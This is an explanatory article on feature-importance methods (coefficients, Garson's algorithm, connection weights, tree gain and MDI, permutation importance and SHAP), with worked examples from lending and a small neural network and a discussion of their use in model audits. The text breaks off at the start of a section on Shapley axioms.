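# Importance read from a model's parameters and attributions for single predictions: what each explains, how they fail, and their use in audits

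## What does it mean for an input to matter to a model?

Feature importance is a score for how much an input matters to a trained machine-learning model. The inputs, or features, are the quantities the model receives about a case, such as an applicant's income, a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel. The model combines them with a formula, and training on past cases sets the formula's constants, called parameters. A modern model can have too many parameters for anyone to tell from reading them why one applicant scored lower than another, so researchers have devised dozens of ways to summarize a model as one number per input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists what people hope to do with these numbers: find faults in a model or its training data, discover scientific associations, and learn which inputs to change to get a different outcome.

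Two kinds of importance score are in common use. Parameter-based importance comes from the fitted model and stays the same for every case. A local attribution divides a single prediction among that case's input features. The best-known local methods are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015).

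### One number for the model, one for the applicant

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear formula, which multiplies each input by a constant and adds up the results:

score = 400 + 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 6 × years of credit history

The 2 is the coefficient of income. An extra $1,000 of income adds 2 points, whoever earns it, so this one number describes the role of income in the whole model. (It also depends on the unit. With income in dollars, the same model would have a coefficient of 0.002.)

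Suppose an applicant earns $45,000 and has 10 years of credit history, which gives her a score of 550. The average applicant earns $60,000, has 12 years of history and scores 592, so she is 42 points below average. Her income accounts for 2 × (45 − 60) = −30 of those points, and her credit history for 6 × (10 − 12) = −12. These numbers depend on her own income and history. An applicant with average income would get a zero for income, although the coefficient would still be 2.

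For a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP computes the coefficient times the input's difference from its average, as Lundberg and Lee note. The idea is much older than SHAP. *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (2021) attributes the term "situational importance" for this quantity to work by Achen in 1982. The terms are still not standard. Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, uses "importance" for the coefficient and "influence" for the applicant's number, while Lundberg and Lee call the applicant's number an importance value as well. When two analysts report the "importance" of income, one may therefore mean the coefficient, 2, and the other the applicant's number, −30.

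Främling's example is a student's weighted average grade. Each course is weighted by its credits, which determine how far it can move the average. We can't say whether physics helped or hurt this student without choosing a group of students to compare her with.

The choice of comparison has practical consequences. When a US lender refuses credit, it must disclose its principal reasons, and *Comment for 1002.9*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes how a lender with a scoring system may select them. One acceptable method picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Another uses the average of those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that the pass mark here is 580, and that people who barely pass have somewhat lower incomes than the average applicant but longer credit histories:

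| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who barely pass |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | $60,000 | $48,000 |
| Average credit history | 12 years | 15 years |
| Average score | 592 | 586 |
| Her points from income | −30 | −6 |
| Her points from credit history | −12 | −30 |

Both columns describe the same model, applicant and decision, but her main reason for refusal changes from income to credit history. Neither column is wrong. One can also subtract nothing and report the coefficient times the value, which gives income +90 points. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, treat this as a legitimate attribution too, but one that compares her with a person who earns zero. SHAP compares her with a set of cases, called the background data, while other methods use a single reference point, called a baseline.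 Every local method requires a choice of this kind, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that none is free of assumptions.

### A small neural network

In a linear model both numbers are easy to get. Most models that need explaining are not linear, and a very small neural network is enough to show the difficulty. It will serve as the running example:

f(x1, x2) = relu(x1) + relu(−x1) + 0.5 relu(x2)

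A neural network passes numbers from its inputs through one or more layers of hidden units to an output. Each connection has a weight, a parameter that multiplies the number passing along it. Each hidden unit adds up what it receives and applies a simple function to the sum. The network here uses relu (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. It has no biases, the constants that many networks also add inside each unit.

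The example has three hidden units and six weights:

| Hidden unit | Receives | Weight in | Weight out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | x1 | −1 | 1 |
| C | x2 | 1 | 0.5 |

When x1 = −2 and x2 = 2, unit A receives −2 and passes on 0. Unit B receives −2 × −1 = 2 and passes on 2. Unit C receives 2 and passes on 2, which its outgoing weight halves to 1. The output is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3.

Unit A responds only when x1 is positive and unit B only when it is negative, so together they produce the absolute value of x1. The whole network therefore simplifies to |x1| + 0.5 relu(x2). The two inputs are independent of each other, and each is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. That makes nine equally likely cases, with an average output of 5/3:

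| | x1 = −2 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = −2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x2 = 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

All six of this model's weights are visible, and anyone can check its outputs by hand, but x1 no longer has a coefficient. Increasing x1 from −2 to 0 lowers the output by 2, and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output by 2. To summarize x1 in a single number, an analyst has to choose how to combine either the two weights that lead out of it or its effects across the nine cases, and different choices give different numbers.

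### Global or local, from parameters or from predictions

Importance scores can be sorted by their scope and by how they are computed. A global score describes the model as a whole, while a local score describes one prediction. Some scores are computed from the model's parameters, and others from its outputs when it is run on data.

Writers often treat global importance as a property of the model alone. Haufe and colleagues, for example, define a global attribution as "a property of the model only" and a local one as depending on the input as well. Their definition of global attribution fits a coefficient, but some global scores also depend on data. If the lender opens a branch in a town where every applicant earns $50,000, the coefficient of income is still 2. But a global score based on how much predictions vary with income among those applicants would be zero, because they all earn the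 same amount.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate methods that analyse a model's components, such as regression weights, from methods that alter the input data and study the predictions. They then divide the second group into local and global methods. The terms "model-specific" and "model-agnostic" describe whether a method works for only one type of model or for any, not whether it is local or global. Course slides from LMU Munich, also titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, list a tree-based importance score and LRP as model-specific, though the first is global and the second local. Definitions of "local" and "global" also vary between papers, so they are worth checking. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls a model's rate of change at one input a "local" explanation and the same rate multiplied by the input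 a "global" one.

With the usual meanings, the main methods fall into place as follows:

| | Global: one score per feature for the whole model | Local: one score per feature for each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| From the fitted parameters alone | Coefficients, connection weights, tree gain | None, since a local score needs the values of the case |
| From predictions on data | Permutation importance, mean absolute SHAP | SHAP |
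| From the parameters and the values of the case | Averages of LRP over many cases | LRP |

Connection weights extend the idea of a coefficient to neural networks by multiplying the weights along each path from an input to the output and adding up the products. Tree gain applies to models built from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of splits such as "income above $50,000". It adds up how much the splits on a feature improved the model's fit during training. The score therefore depends on the training data, but like a coefficient, it is fixed once training ends.

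LRP is hard to classify because it relies on the parameters as closely as connection weights do, yet its answer changes from case to case. It starts from one prediction and works backwards through the network, dividing the credit at each unit among its incoming connections in proportion to each connection's weight times the signal that this particular input sent along it. SHAP can be hard to classify too. Its general form only requires running the model on altered inputs, but Lundberg and Lee also give faster versions for particular kinds of model, and the one for linear models works directly from the coefficients. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* uses the linear case to argue that the categories blur: a coefficient times a feature's value, minus the average effect, is a Shapley value, which is normally the standard example of a method that ignores a model's insides.

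### Importance measured on data

Permutation importance is the simplest of the global methods that rely on predictions. It measures the model's average error on a set of cases with known outcomes, then shuffles one feature among the cases and measures the error again. If the feature is income, each applicant gets another applicant's income and keeps their other values. The shuffled column has the same spread of incomes but no longer carries any information about who repaid. If the error rises, the model was relying on income for its accuracy.

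Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the ratio of the error with the feature scrambled to the error without scrambling. A ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance. The ratio can fall below 1, for instance when a model treats a feature as a good sign although it is a bad one, so that random values produce less error than the real ones.

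Shuffling a feature's values doesn't change the model. An ablation study of the kind that Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* trains a new model without the feature and compares the errors. The results of the two methods can differ considerably. If two features carry the same information, a model trained without one uses the other, so both appear unimportant in the ablation study, however heavily the original model used them.

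Mean absolute SHAP aggregates local attributions by averaging the absolute SHAP values of a feature over all cases. It measures how far the feature moves the output, whether or not the movement improves the prediction. Suppose a model has picked up a chance pattern and gives real weight to the applicant's birth month. On new applicants, birth month will have a clearly positive mean absolute SHAP and a permutation ratio of about 1. Both results are correct, because the model does use birth month but doing so doesn't improve its predictions. Främling doubts that averaging such influence values is a reasonable way to estimate importance at all. But the size of the movement may be exactly what an auditor needs to measure when checking whether a forbidden input moves decisions.

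### Faithfulness, stability and audits

A score is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. The usual test is whether removing high-scoring features changes the prediction more than removing low-scoring ones. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so Koenen and Wright list the common workarounds: set the feature to zero or some other baseline, draw a plausible value given the other features, or retrain without it. For the applicant above, setting income to zero lowers the model's output by 90 points and setting it to the average raises it by 30, so even the direction of the effect depends on which one is used. Haufe and colleagues add that definitions of faithfulness often lack mathematical rigour. Faithfulness also concerns only the model, so a score can match the lender's formula perfectly without showing whether a raise would make this applicant more likely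 to repay.

Stability is the degree to which a score stays the same when it should, such as when someone retrains the model on a fresh sample from the same population, repeats a calculation that involves random draws, or changes the input trivially. A method can be stable in one of these cases but not another. For example, a coefficient is the same every time it is read, but may change a lot after retraining. Stability alone is of little use, since a method that gave every feature a score of 1 would be perfectly stable.

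Both properties matter most in an audit, where someone examines a model against a stated requirement and must report a finding. The auditor may work for the developer, a regulator or a newspaper. An audit question may concern the whole model, such as whether it relies on race, or a single decision, such as why the lender refused this applicant. For refusals like this, the CFPB's commentary requires that the stated reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

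Access to the model limits the choice of method as much as the question does. Fisher and colleagues studied how much COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, depends on race and sex. They couldn't read its coefficients because the formula is proprietary. Instead, they used public criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to calculate the most and the least that any model in a broad class could rely on race and sex while still predicting the COMPAS score well. They concluded that race, sex and the unmeasured factors they might stand in for were probably not the dominant influences on the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one of the well-performing models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which no outsider can confirm without seeing the formula.

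## How is importance computed from a model's fitted parameters?

An auditor with full access to a model can compute importance from its parameters without running the model on any cases. Nobody outside the company that developed COMPAS had such access to it. The computation is easiest for a linear model, where each input has one coefficient. In a neural network or a collection of decision trees, one input may affect the output through hundreds of parameters, so the auditor needs a rule for combining them.

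### Linear models

A coefficient depends on its input's unit, so ranking inputs by their coefficients can mislead. The lender's formula adds 2 points per $1,000 of income and 6 points per year of credit history. That doesn't make credit history three times as important as income, because a year and $1,000 are not comparable amounts.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, studied a pair of enzymes that together take the colour out of a dye. One of their models is a linear formula for the speed of the process:

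speed = 0.98 + 0.07 × enzyme ratio − 12.71 × dye concentration − 0.53 × product concentration

The coefficient of dye concentration is about 180 times that of the enzyme ratio. But the size of the concentration's coefficient depends on the unit used, while the ratio, which ranged from 1:10 to 10:1 in the experiments, has no unit. If the dye concentration were expressed in a unit a thousand times smaller, its coefficient would be about 0.013 and it would rank last of the three.

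The usual remedy is to standardise the coefficients by multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input, which is roughly the typical distance of a case from the average. Suppose that the standard deviation is $25,000 for applicants' incomes and 5 years for their credit histories. The standardised coefficients are then 2 × 25 = 50 points for income and 6 × 5 = 30 points for credit history. Income now ranks first, whether it is measured in dollars, cents or euros.

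Standardising makes the score depend on a set of cases as well as on the formula. At a branch where incomes have a standard deviation of only $5,000, income drops to 10 points and credit history ranks first, although the formula is the same. This may suit an analyst who wants to know what separates the applicants at that branch, but it is misleading for one who wants to know how the formula would treat an unusual applicant.

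Multiplying coefficients by standard deviations also lowers the scores of rare events. Suppose the lender subtracts 200 points for a past bankruptcy, which 1% of applicants have. The standard deviation of a yes/no input with frequency p is the square root of p(1 − p), here about 0.1. Bankruptcy therefore scores 20 points, the lowest of the three inputs, even though losing 200 points would lead to rejection for almost any applicant. In 2008 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed dividing numerical inputs by two standard deviations and leaving yes/no inputs as they are. Income then scores 100, credit history 60 and bankruptcy 200, which moves bankruptcy from last to first. Both scales are reasonable, so an analyst who reports a ranking should also report the scale.

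When an input has several categories, its coefficients depend on which category the formula starts from, and no rescaling can solve this. Suppose the formula adds nothing for applicants from the north, 10 points for the south and 30 for the west. The lender could instead start from the west, subtract 20 points for the south and 30 for the north, and raise the constant by 30. Every applicant would get the same score, but the coefficient for the south would change from +10 to −20.

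Standardising also doesn't make scores comparable when one model uses income and another uses the logarithm of income. Covert and colleagues designed their own global measure, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), to avoid this. SAGE divides a model's predictive power among its inputs, and its values stay the same under any reversible transformation of an input, so it doesn't matter whether a model uses gene counts or their logarithms. But SAGE needs data with known outcomes and many runs of the model, while a coefficient needs neither. (A further weakness of coefficients, that training can divide the weight between two strongly correlated inputs in many ways, concerns their stability.)

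### Neural networks: Garson's algorithm

In a neural network, an input affects the output through every hidden unit it feeds. The survey *Feature Saliency Measures* describes a family of scores based on the size of each input's vector of outgoing weights. In the example network, x1 has outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which form a vector of length 1.41, and x2 has a single outgoing weight of 1, which gives a length of 1. These scores leave out the weights from the hidden units to the output.

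G. David Garson published a rule in 1991 that takes in the whole path, at least on the face of it. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and one output. In the form that A. T. C. Goh set out in 1995, it has four steps:

1. For each input and each hidden unit, multiply the absolute value of the weight in by the absolute value of the weight out.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide every product by the unit's total. This gives each input a share of the unit.
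3. Add up each input's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the scores sum to 1.

In the example, units A and B receive only x1, and unit C receives only x2. Each input therefore has a 100% share of every unit it feeds. The shares add up to 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, so the final scores are 2/3 and 1/3.

The weights out of the hidden units played no part in this result. Step 1 multiplies every product in a hidden unit by the same outgoing weight, and step 2 divides it out again. With w for the weights into hidden unit h, v for the weight out of it, and a sum over all inputs k:

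|w(i,h)| × |v(h)| / Σ |w(k,h)| × |v(h)| = |w(i,h)| / Σ |w(k,h)|

Every hidden unit therefore counts equally in the scores, no matter how much it affects the output. If unit C had an outgoing weight of 1,000 instead of 0.5, x2 would dominate the model, but the scores would still be 2/3 and 1/3.

The cancellation also occurs in NeuralNetTools, a package for the statistical language R. In the source code of its *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*, one line multiplies by the outgoing weights and a later line divides by each hidden unit's total. Ding and colleagues derive the cancellation algebraically and call the result Garson's original algorithm. They prefer a modified version that first computes the shares from the incoming weights and then multiplies each share by the outgoing weight, so the outgoing weight still affects the result. On the example network, the modified version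 gives x1 a total of 1 + 1 = 2 and x2 a total of 0.5, or 80% and 20%.

Applied papers use both versions under the same name. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives a "Garson equation" that includes the outgoing weight. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites Using Artificial Neural Networks* gives one without it. The formula in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* contains squared weights and matches neither version, and R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) provides code for a variant that keeps the sign of the effect. A percentage labelled "Garson" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the formula.

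All versions that use absolute values share another weakness, which Kingston, Maier and Lambert point out in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*. An input may raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. The two effects offset each other, but Garson's algorithm adds their absolute values, so the input looks more important than it is.

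### Neural networks: connection weights

The ecologists Julian Olden and Donald Jackson kept the signs of the weights. To get an input's connection weight, they multiply the weights along each path from that input to the output, then add up the products. If the hidden units and the output pass on their sums without applying a relu or other nonlinear function, the whole network is a linear formula. Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, show that the connection weights are then exactly the coefficients of that formula.

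To extend the calculation to several hidden layers, the analyst writes the weights between each layer and the next as a matrix and multiplies the matrices together, so that the result includes every path from input to output. NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using connection weights* does this and also adds the weights of any direct connections from input to output, although according to its notes the original method didn't cover direct connections. According to the same notes, scores shouldn't be compared between models, because they depend on the size of each model's weights.

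On the example network, the connection weight of x2 is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. For x1 it is 1 × 1 through unit A plus −1 × 1 through unit B, which is 0. This score gives x1 no importance, even though x1 accounts for four fifths of the variance of the output (its average squared distance from the mean) across the nine cases. The calculation fails because units A and B are never both active on the same case, but their contributions are added as if both were always on.

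Inputs whose effect reverses are common. Park and Lek (2016), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the number of fish species at 191 sites in a French river system. The predicted number rose with the share of forest in the surrounding land up to about 40% and fell beyond that. A score that adds positive and negative effects will understate the role of forest, though the effects cancel completely only if they are equally strong. The enzyme ratio studied by Ding and colleagues also had an optimum, with slower reactions on either side, but connection weights and the modified version of Garson's algorithm both still ranked it first of three inputs.

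### Equal functions, unequal scores

Different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an attribution method should give equal results for networks that compute the same function, a requirement they call implementation invariance. They meant it for attributions for single predictions, but it makes as much sense for a global score.

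Garson's algorithm fails it. If unit C in the example is replaced with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.25, together they contribute 0.25 relu(x2) + 0.25 relu(x2) = 0.5 relu(x2), so the function is unchanged. But x2 now has two hidden units of its own, so the scores change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2.

The modified version gives the same scores after this change, because each copy counts for half as much, but its scores can change when a unit's weights are rescaled. If unit C's incoming weight is 10 instead of 1 and its outgoing weight is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the output is again the same, since relu(10 × x2) is 10 times relu(x2), but the score of x2 falls from 20% to about 2%.

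Neither change affects connection weights, because the products stay the same or add up to the same total. But two networks that compute the same function can have different connection weights. For inputs between −2 and 2, the function that returns x can be written as relu(x) − relu(−x), which gives a connection weight of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, or as relu(x + 5) − 5, which gives 1. The score of x1 in the example network can change in the same way, since |x1| equals 2 relu(x1) − relu(x1 + 5) + 5 for every x1 above −5. Written this way, x1 has a connection weight of 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0, which makes it twice as important as x2 instead of irrelevant.

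| Weights of the example network (scores for x1, x2) | Garson, Goh's form | Garson, outgoing weight kept | Connection weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first given | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.5 |
| Unit C split into two copies | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0.5 |
| Unit C with weight in × 10, weight out ÷ 10 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0, 0.5 |
| x1 part written with relu(x1 + 5) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.86, 0.14 | 1, 0.5 |

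All four networks give the same output in all nine cases, and none of the three scores is the same for all four. (The 80% in the first row matches the share of the variance due to x1, but that is a coincidence, as the third row shows.)

The slopes of the output at extreme inputs explain the last row. In a network with one layer of relu units, the connection weight of an input always equals the slope of the output when that input is very large plus the slope when it is very negative. The function relu(x + 5) − 5 returns x down to −5 and is flat below that, so its two slopes are 1 and 0. Two networks can therefore agree on every input they will ever receive and still have different connection weights, because they would respond differently to inputs far outside the data.

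How much this matters depends on what the score is for. An engineer who wants to remove redundant parts of a network needs to know how that particular network works, and for that purpose having two copies of a hidden unit is different from having one. An auditor who asks which inputs drive a lender's decisions needs the same answer for any two models that make the same decisions. Applied researchers usually ask the auditor's kind of question.

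### Tests on data

The scores might still work well on the networks that training produces. Ecologists, who adopted neural networks early, tested this and disagreed about the result.

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) compared seven methods on ecological data in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*. They found partial derivatives the most useful, according to Park and Lek. This method computes, for each case, how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Unlike a single score per input, it can show that an effect reverses, as the effect of forest on the number of fish species did.

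Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, objected that comparing methods on a real dataset can't show which is accurate, because nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. They simulated data with known relationships, trained networks on the data and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it most.

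This is good evidence against Garson's algorithm and fits the algebra above, but it is weaker evidence for connection weights in general. The simulation scores rankings against one true rank for each input, which is easy to define if each input pushes the outcome steadily in one direction. On such data a network behaves much like a linear model, and connection weights behave much like coefficients. Including an input like x1, whose strong effect changes direction, would have exposed the main weakness of connection weights. Later work by ecologists suggests the matter remained open. Park and Lek report that in 2015 Fischer found Garson's method preferable to connection weights, and Giam and Olden proposed a new measure for both linear and nonlinear data, based on how much of the variance in the outcome each input alone explains.

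Even linear data don't guarantee sensible connection weights. Kingston and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, plus random noise. They then trained two networks to predict the next value. One had only the three relevant inputs and no hidden units, while the other had the previous 15 values as inputs and two hidden units.

| Steps back | True coefficient | Connection weight, 3 inputs | Connection weight, 15 inputs |
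|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.315 | 0.871 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
| 9 | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| 12 | 0 | not an input | 3.498 |
| 13 | 0 | not an input | 3.530 |
| Prediction error | | 0.544 | 0.542 |

In the larger network, two irrelevant inputs had the highest connection weights, each more than 2.5 times that of any relevant input. Its prediction error was nevertheless slightly lower, and the two networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable on a graph. Kingston and colleagues conclude that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship and that this didn't show in its prediction error. But the connection weights may instead exaggerate how much the network used those two inputs, because a hidden unit with large weights can still pass on little change if its activation function levels off for large signals. The weights alone don't show which explanation is right.

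Olden and Jackson had proposed a test for such cases in 2002, and Kingston and colleagues used a variant of it:

1. Train the network and record each input's connection weight.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the cases, so that no real relationship is left, and train a new network on the shuffled data.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, to see what connection weights arise by chance.
4. Keep an input only if its real connection weight exceeds 95% of its chance values. Remove the others and start again.

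Kingston and colleagues applied a similar criterion to the hidden units. After four rounds with one training algorithm and seven with another, the test had removed all 12 irrelevant inputs and all the hidden units, and the remaining weights were close to the true coefficients. The test requires retraining the network many times, so it is practical only for small networks. It is also narrower than a ranking because it checks only whether a weight is larger than chance would produce, so an input with a tiny but real effect can pass.

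In *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models*, Maier, Humphrey and colleagues (2016) note that the weights of a trained network have no direct physical meaning. They use the importance of each input only as a plausibility check, to see whether the model agrees with what scientists already know about a river or catchment. An implausible score is a reason to investigate further, but the score may be wrong rather than the model, because scores depend so much on how a network happens to implement its function.

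Lymperopoulos and Kanellopoulou (2026), in *From Weight Perturbation to Feature Attribution for Explaining Fully Connected Neural Networks*, change the weights attached to a feature, whereas most methods change the feature's value. They want to avoid feeding the model unrealistic inputs, such as a picture with a grey square in it. They report that, on simple networks, their results are competitive with established methods at finding the relevant parts of images. A feature enters the network only as its value times a weight, so halving or zeroing all its weights has the same effect as halving or zeroing its value. Changing the weights therefore does something new only if they change by different proportions.

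### Decision trees: counting splits and adding up gain

A decision tree's parameters are the feature and threshold at each split and the prediction for each final group of cases. One common importance score is the number of splits that use a feature. The other is gain, the total improvement in fit from those splits. For numerical outcomes, the error is the sum over all cases of the squared difference between the outcome and its group's average, and a split's gain is the reduction in this sum. For outcomes that are classes, such as "repaid" and "defaulted", gain is the reduction in impurity, a measure of how mixed each group is. A random forest consists of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the cases, with each split chosen from a random subset of the features. Its usual importance score, mean decrease in impurity (MDI), is the gain averaged over all trees.

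The nine cases of the running example can serve as training data for a tree, with the network's outputs as the outcomes. The outputs average 5/3, and their squared differences from that average add up to 10. Two first splits tie for best, each reducing this total by 2. One splits x1 between −2 and 0, and the other splits x2 between 0 and 2. Either choice leads to a tree that predicts all nine cases perfectly.

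If the tree splits on x1 first, a second split on x1 separates 0 from 2 and reduces the total by another 6. Each of the three resulting groups then needs one split on x2, and each of these splits reduces the total by 2/3. If the tree splits on x2 first, each of the two groups needs two splits on x1, and together these four splits reduce the total by 8.

| Scores for x1, x2 | Tree that splits on x1 first | Tree that splits on x2 first |
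|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 2, 3 | 4, 1 |
| Total gain | 8, 2 | 8, 2 |
| Average gain per split | 4, 0.67 | 2, 2 |

The two trees compute the same function, but the number of splits ranks x2 higher in one and x1 higher in the other. Total gain gives x1 80% in both, which is its share of the variance. Reductions in squared error are never negative, so they can't cancel and hide x1's importance as connection weights do. The average gain per split ranks x1 higher in one tree and produces a tie in the other. Software offers all three measures. XGBoost calls the number of splits "weight" and the average gain per split "gain", so it is worth checking the documentation before comparing results.

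Total gain is the same for both trees here because the effects of x1 and x2 simply add up. When the effect of one feature depends on another, the order of the splits matters. Scott Lundberg, Gabriel Erion and Su-In Lee illustrated this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) with two models that score the risk of an illness from two symptoms:

| | Neither | Fever only | Cough only | Both |
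|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

Model B is model A plus 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more in B. Suppose there is one case of each of the four combinations of fever and cough. The tree for model A splits on fever first, for a gain of 1,600, and then on cough, for a gain of 3,200. In model B, cough is the better first split, with a gain of 2,500, and the split on fever then gains 3,200. Cough's share of the total gain is therefore 67% in model A but only 44% in model B, although B relies on cough more. Lundberg, Erion and Lee call an importance score inconsistent if it can fall when a model's reliance on the feature rises.

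Gain tends to favour whichever feature the tree splits on later, because the joint effect of fever and cough appears only after the first split. This is clearest in Model A, where the two symptoms have identical effects on the prediction but cough gets twice the score of fever. A tree that split on cough first would reverse the scores.

Averaging over both orders removes the problem in this example. In model A, fever and cough then get 2,400 each. In model B, fever still gets 2,400 and cough rises to 3,300. Such an average over all orders is a Shapley value, which gives SHAP its name. Antonio Sutera and colleagues proved in 2021 that MDI equals a Shapley value when the forest has infinitely many fully grown trees and is trained on unlimited data, and each split uses a feature chosen completely at random and separates all of that feature's values at once.

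Real forests don't meet these conditions because they choose the best split among several features, which again puts some features earlier in the trees. Even under the ideal conditions, MDI differs from an average of SHAP values, because it divides the information that the features carry about the outcome, while SHAP divides a prediction.

### Why gain favours features with many values

Gain is also biased toward features that allow more splits. A yes/no feature allows only one, a numerical feature with 100 distinct values allows 99, and a feature with 20 categories allows 524,287, one for each way to sort the categories into two groups. When the tree picks the best split on the training data, a feature with more options has more chances to fit the noise.

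Carolin Strobl and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2007 by training random forests on simulated data in which none of the five inputs was related to the outcome. One input was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. A fair score would have been the same for all five, but the forests' gain-based score rose with the number of categories and was also inflated for the continuous input. The documentation for the software library scikit-learn includes a similar demonstration, which adds a column of random numbers to data on Titanic passengers. MDI ranks that column among the most important features.

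This bias can hide a model's reliance on protected characteristics from an auditor. Sex and race usually have few categories, while income, age and postcode have many possible values, so a ranking by gain tends to push sex and race down the list.

Strobl and colleagues recommended changing how the forest grows. Their method uses a statistical test to choose the feature for each split, then looks for the best threshold, so a feature gets no advantage from having many possible thresholds. It also draws each tree's cases without replacement, because repeated cases create a bias of their own. This doesn't help an auditor who has to examine an existing model. For existing forests, Xiao Li and colleagues proposed in 2019 recalculating the gains with the cases that each tree didn't see in training. A split that only fitted noise brings no improvement on average in those cases.

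Abhineet Agarwal and colleagues proved in *MDI+* (2023) that a feature's MDI in a tree is the amount of variance explained by a linear regression. The regression predicts the outcome from one column for each split on the feature. Each column records whether a case went left, went right or never reached that split. This explains the bias, because adding columns to a regression never worsens its fit to the training data, even if the columns are useless.

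MDI+ improves the regression. It penalises large coefficients, measures the fit by predictions for cases left out of the regression, and adds the feature itself as a column, so that a smooth trend doesn't have to be pieced together from many splits. In simulations by Agarwal and colleagues, MDI+ was better than the usual scores at identifying the features that influenced the outcome. But the analyst has to choose the type of regression and the measure of fit, so two people can get different MDI+ scores from the same forest.

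*Local MDI+* (2025), by Zhongyuan Liang and colleagues, applies the same regression to single cases. Once a tree is written as a linear formula in its splits, a feature's contribution to one prediction is the sum of the terms for its splits, just as the applicant's income contributed points to her score. Liang and colleagues compared the method with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one case. On 12 real datasets, Local MDI+ was about 10% better on average at identifying the features that mattered for individual cases, and its rankings changed less when they retrained the forest.

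## How does SHAP divide one prediction among its inputs?

SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and reveals a case's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. The credit can depend on the order, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised this average in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on the software package of that name, Štrumbelj and Kononenko first used his method to explain predictions in 2010.

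### Averaging over orders

Model A, one of the two illness models above, predicts a risk of 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, its average prediction is 20.

For a patient with both symptoms, learning about the fever raises the expected prediction from 20 to 40, because half of the patients with a fever also have a cough. Learning about the cough then raises it to 80. In this order, fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40, and in the reverse order the amounts swap. Averaged over the two orders, each symptom gets 30 points, and together they account for the 60-point difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

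Ten features have more than 3.6 million orders. The Shapley formula saves work by grouping the orders in which the same features come before feature i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorial fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one of the other two features, and 1/3 when it contains both.

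### What the axioms rule out

The usual argument for this formula is that no other has all four of the following properties, or axioms:

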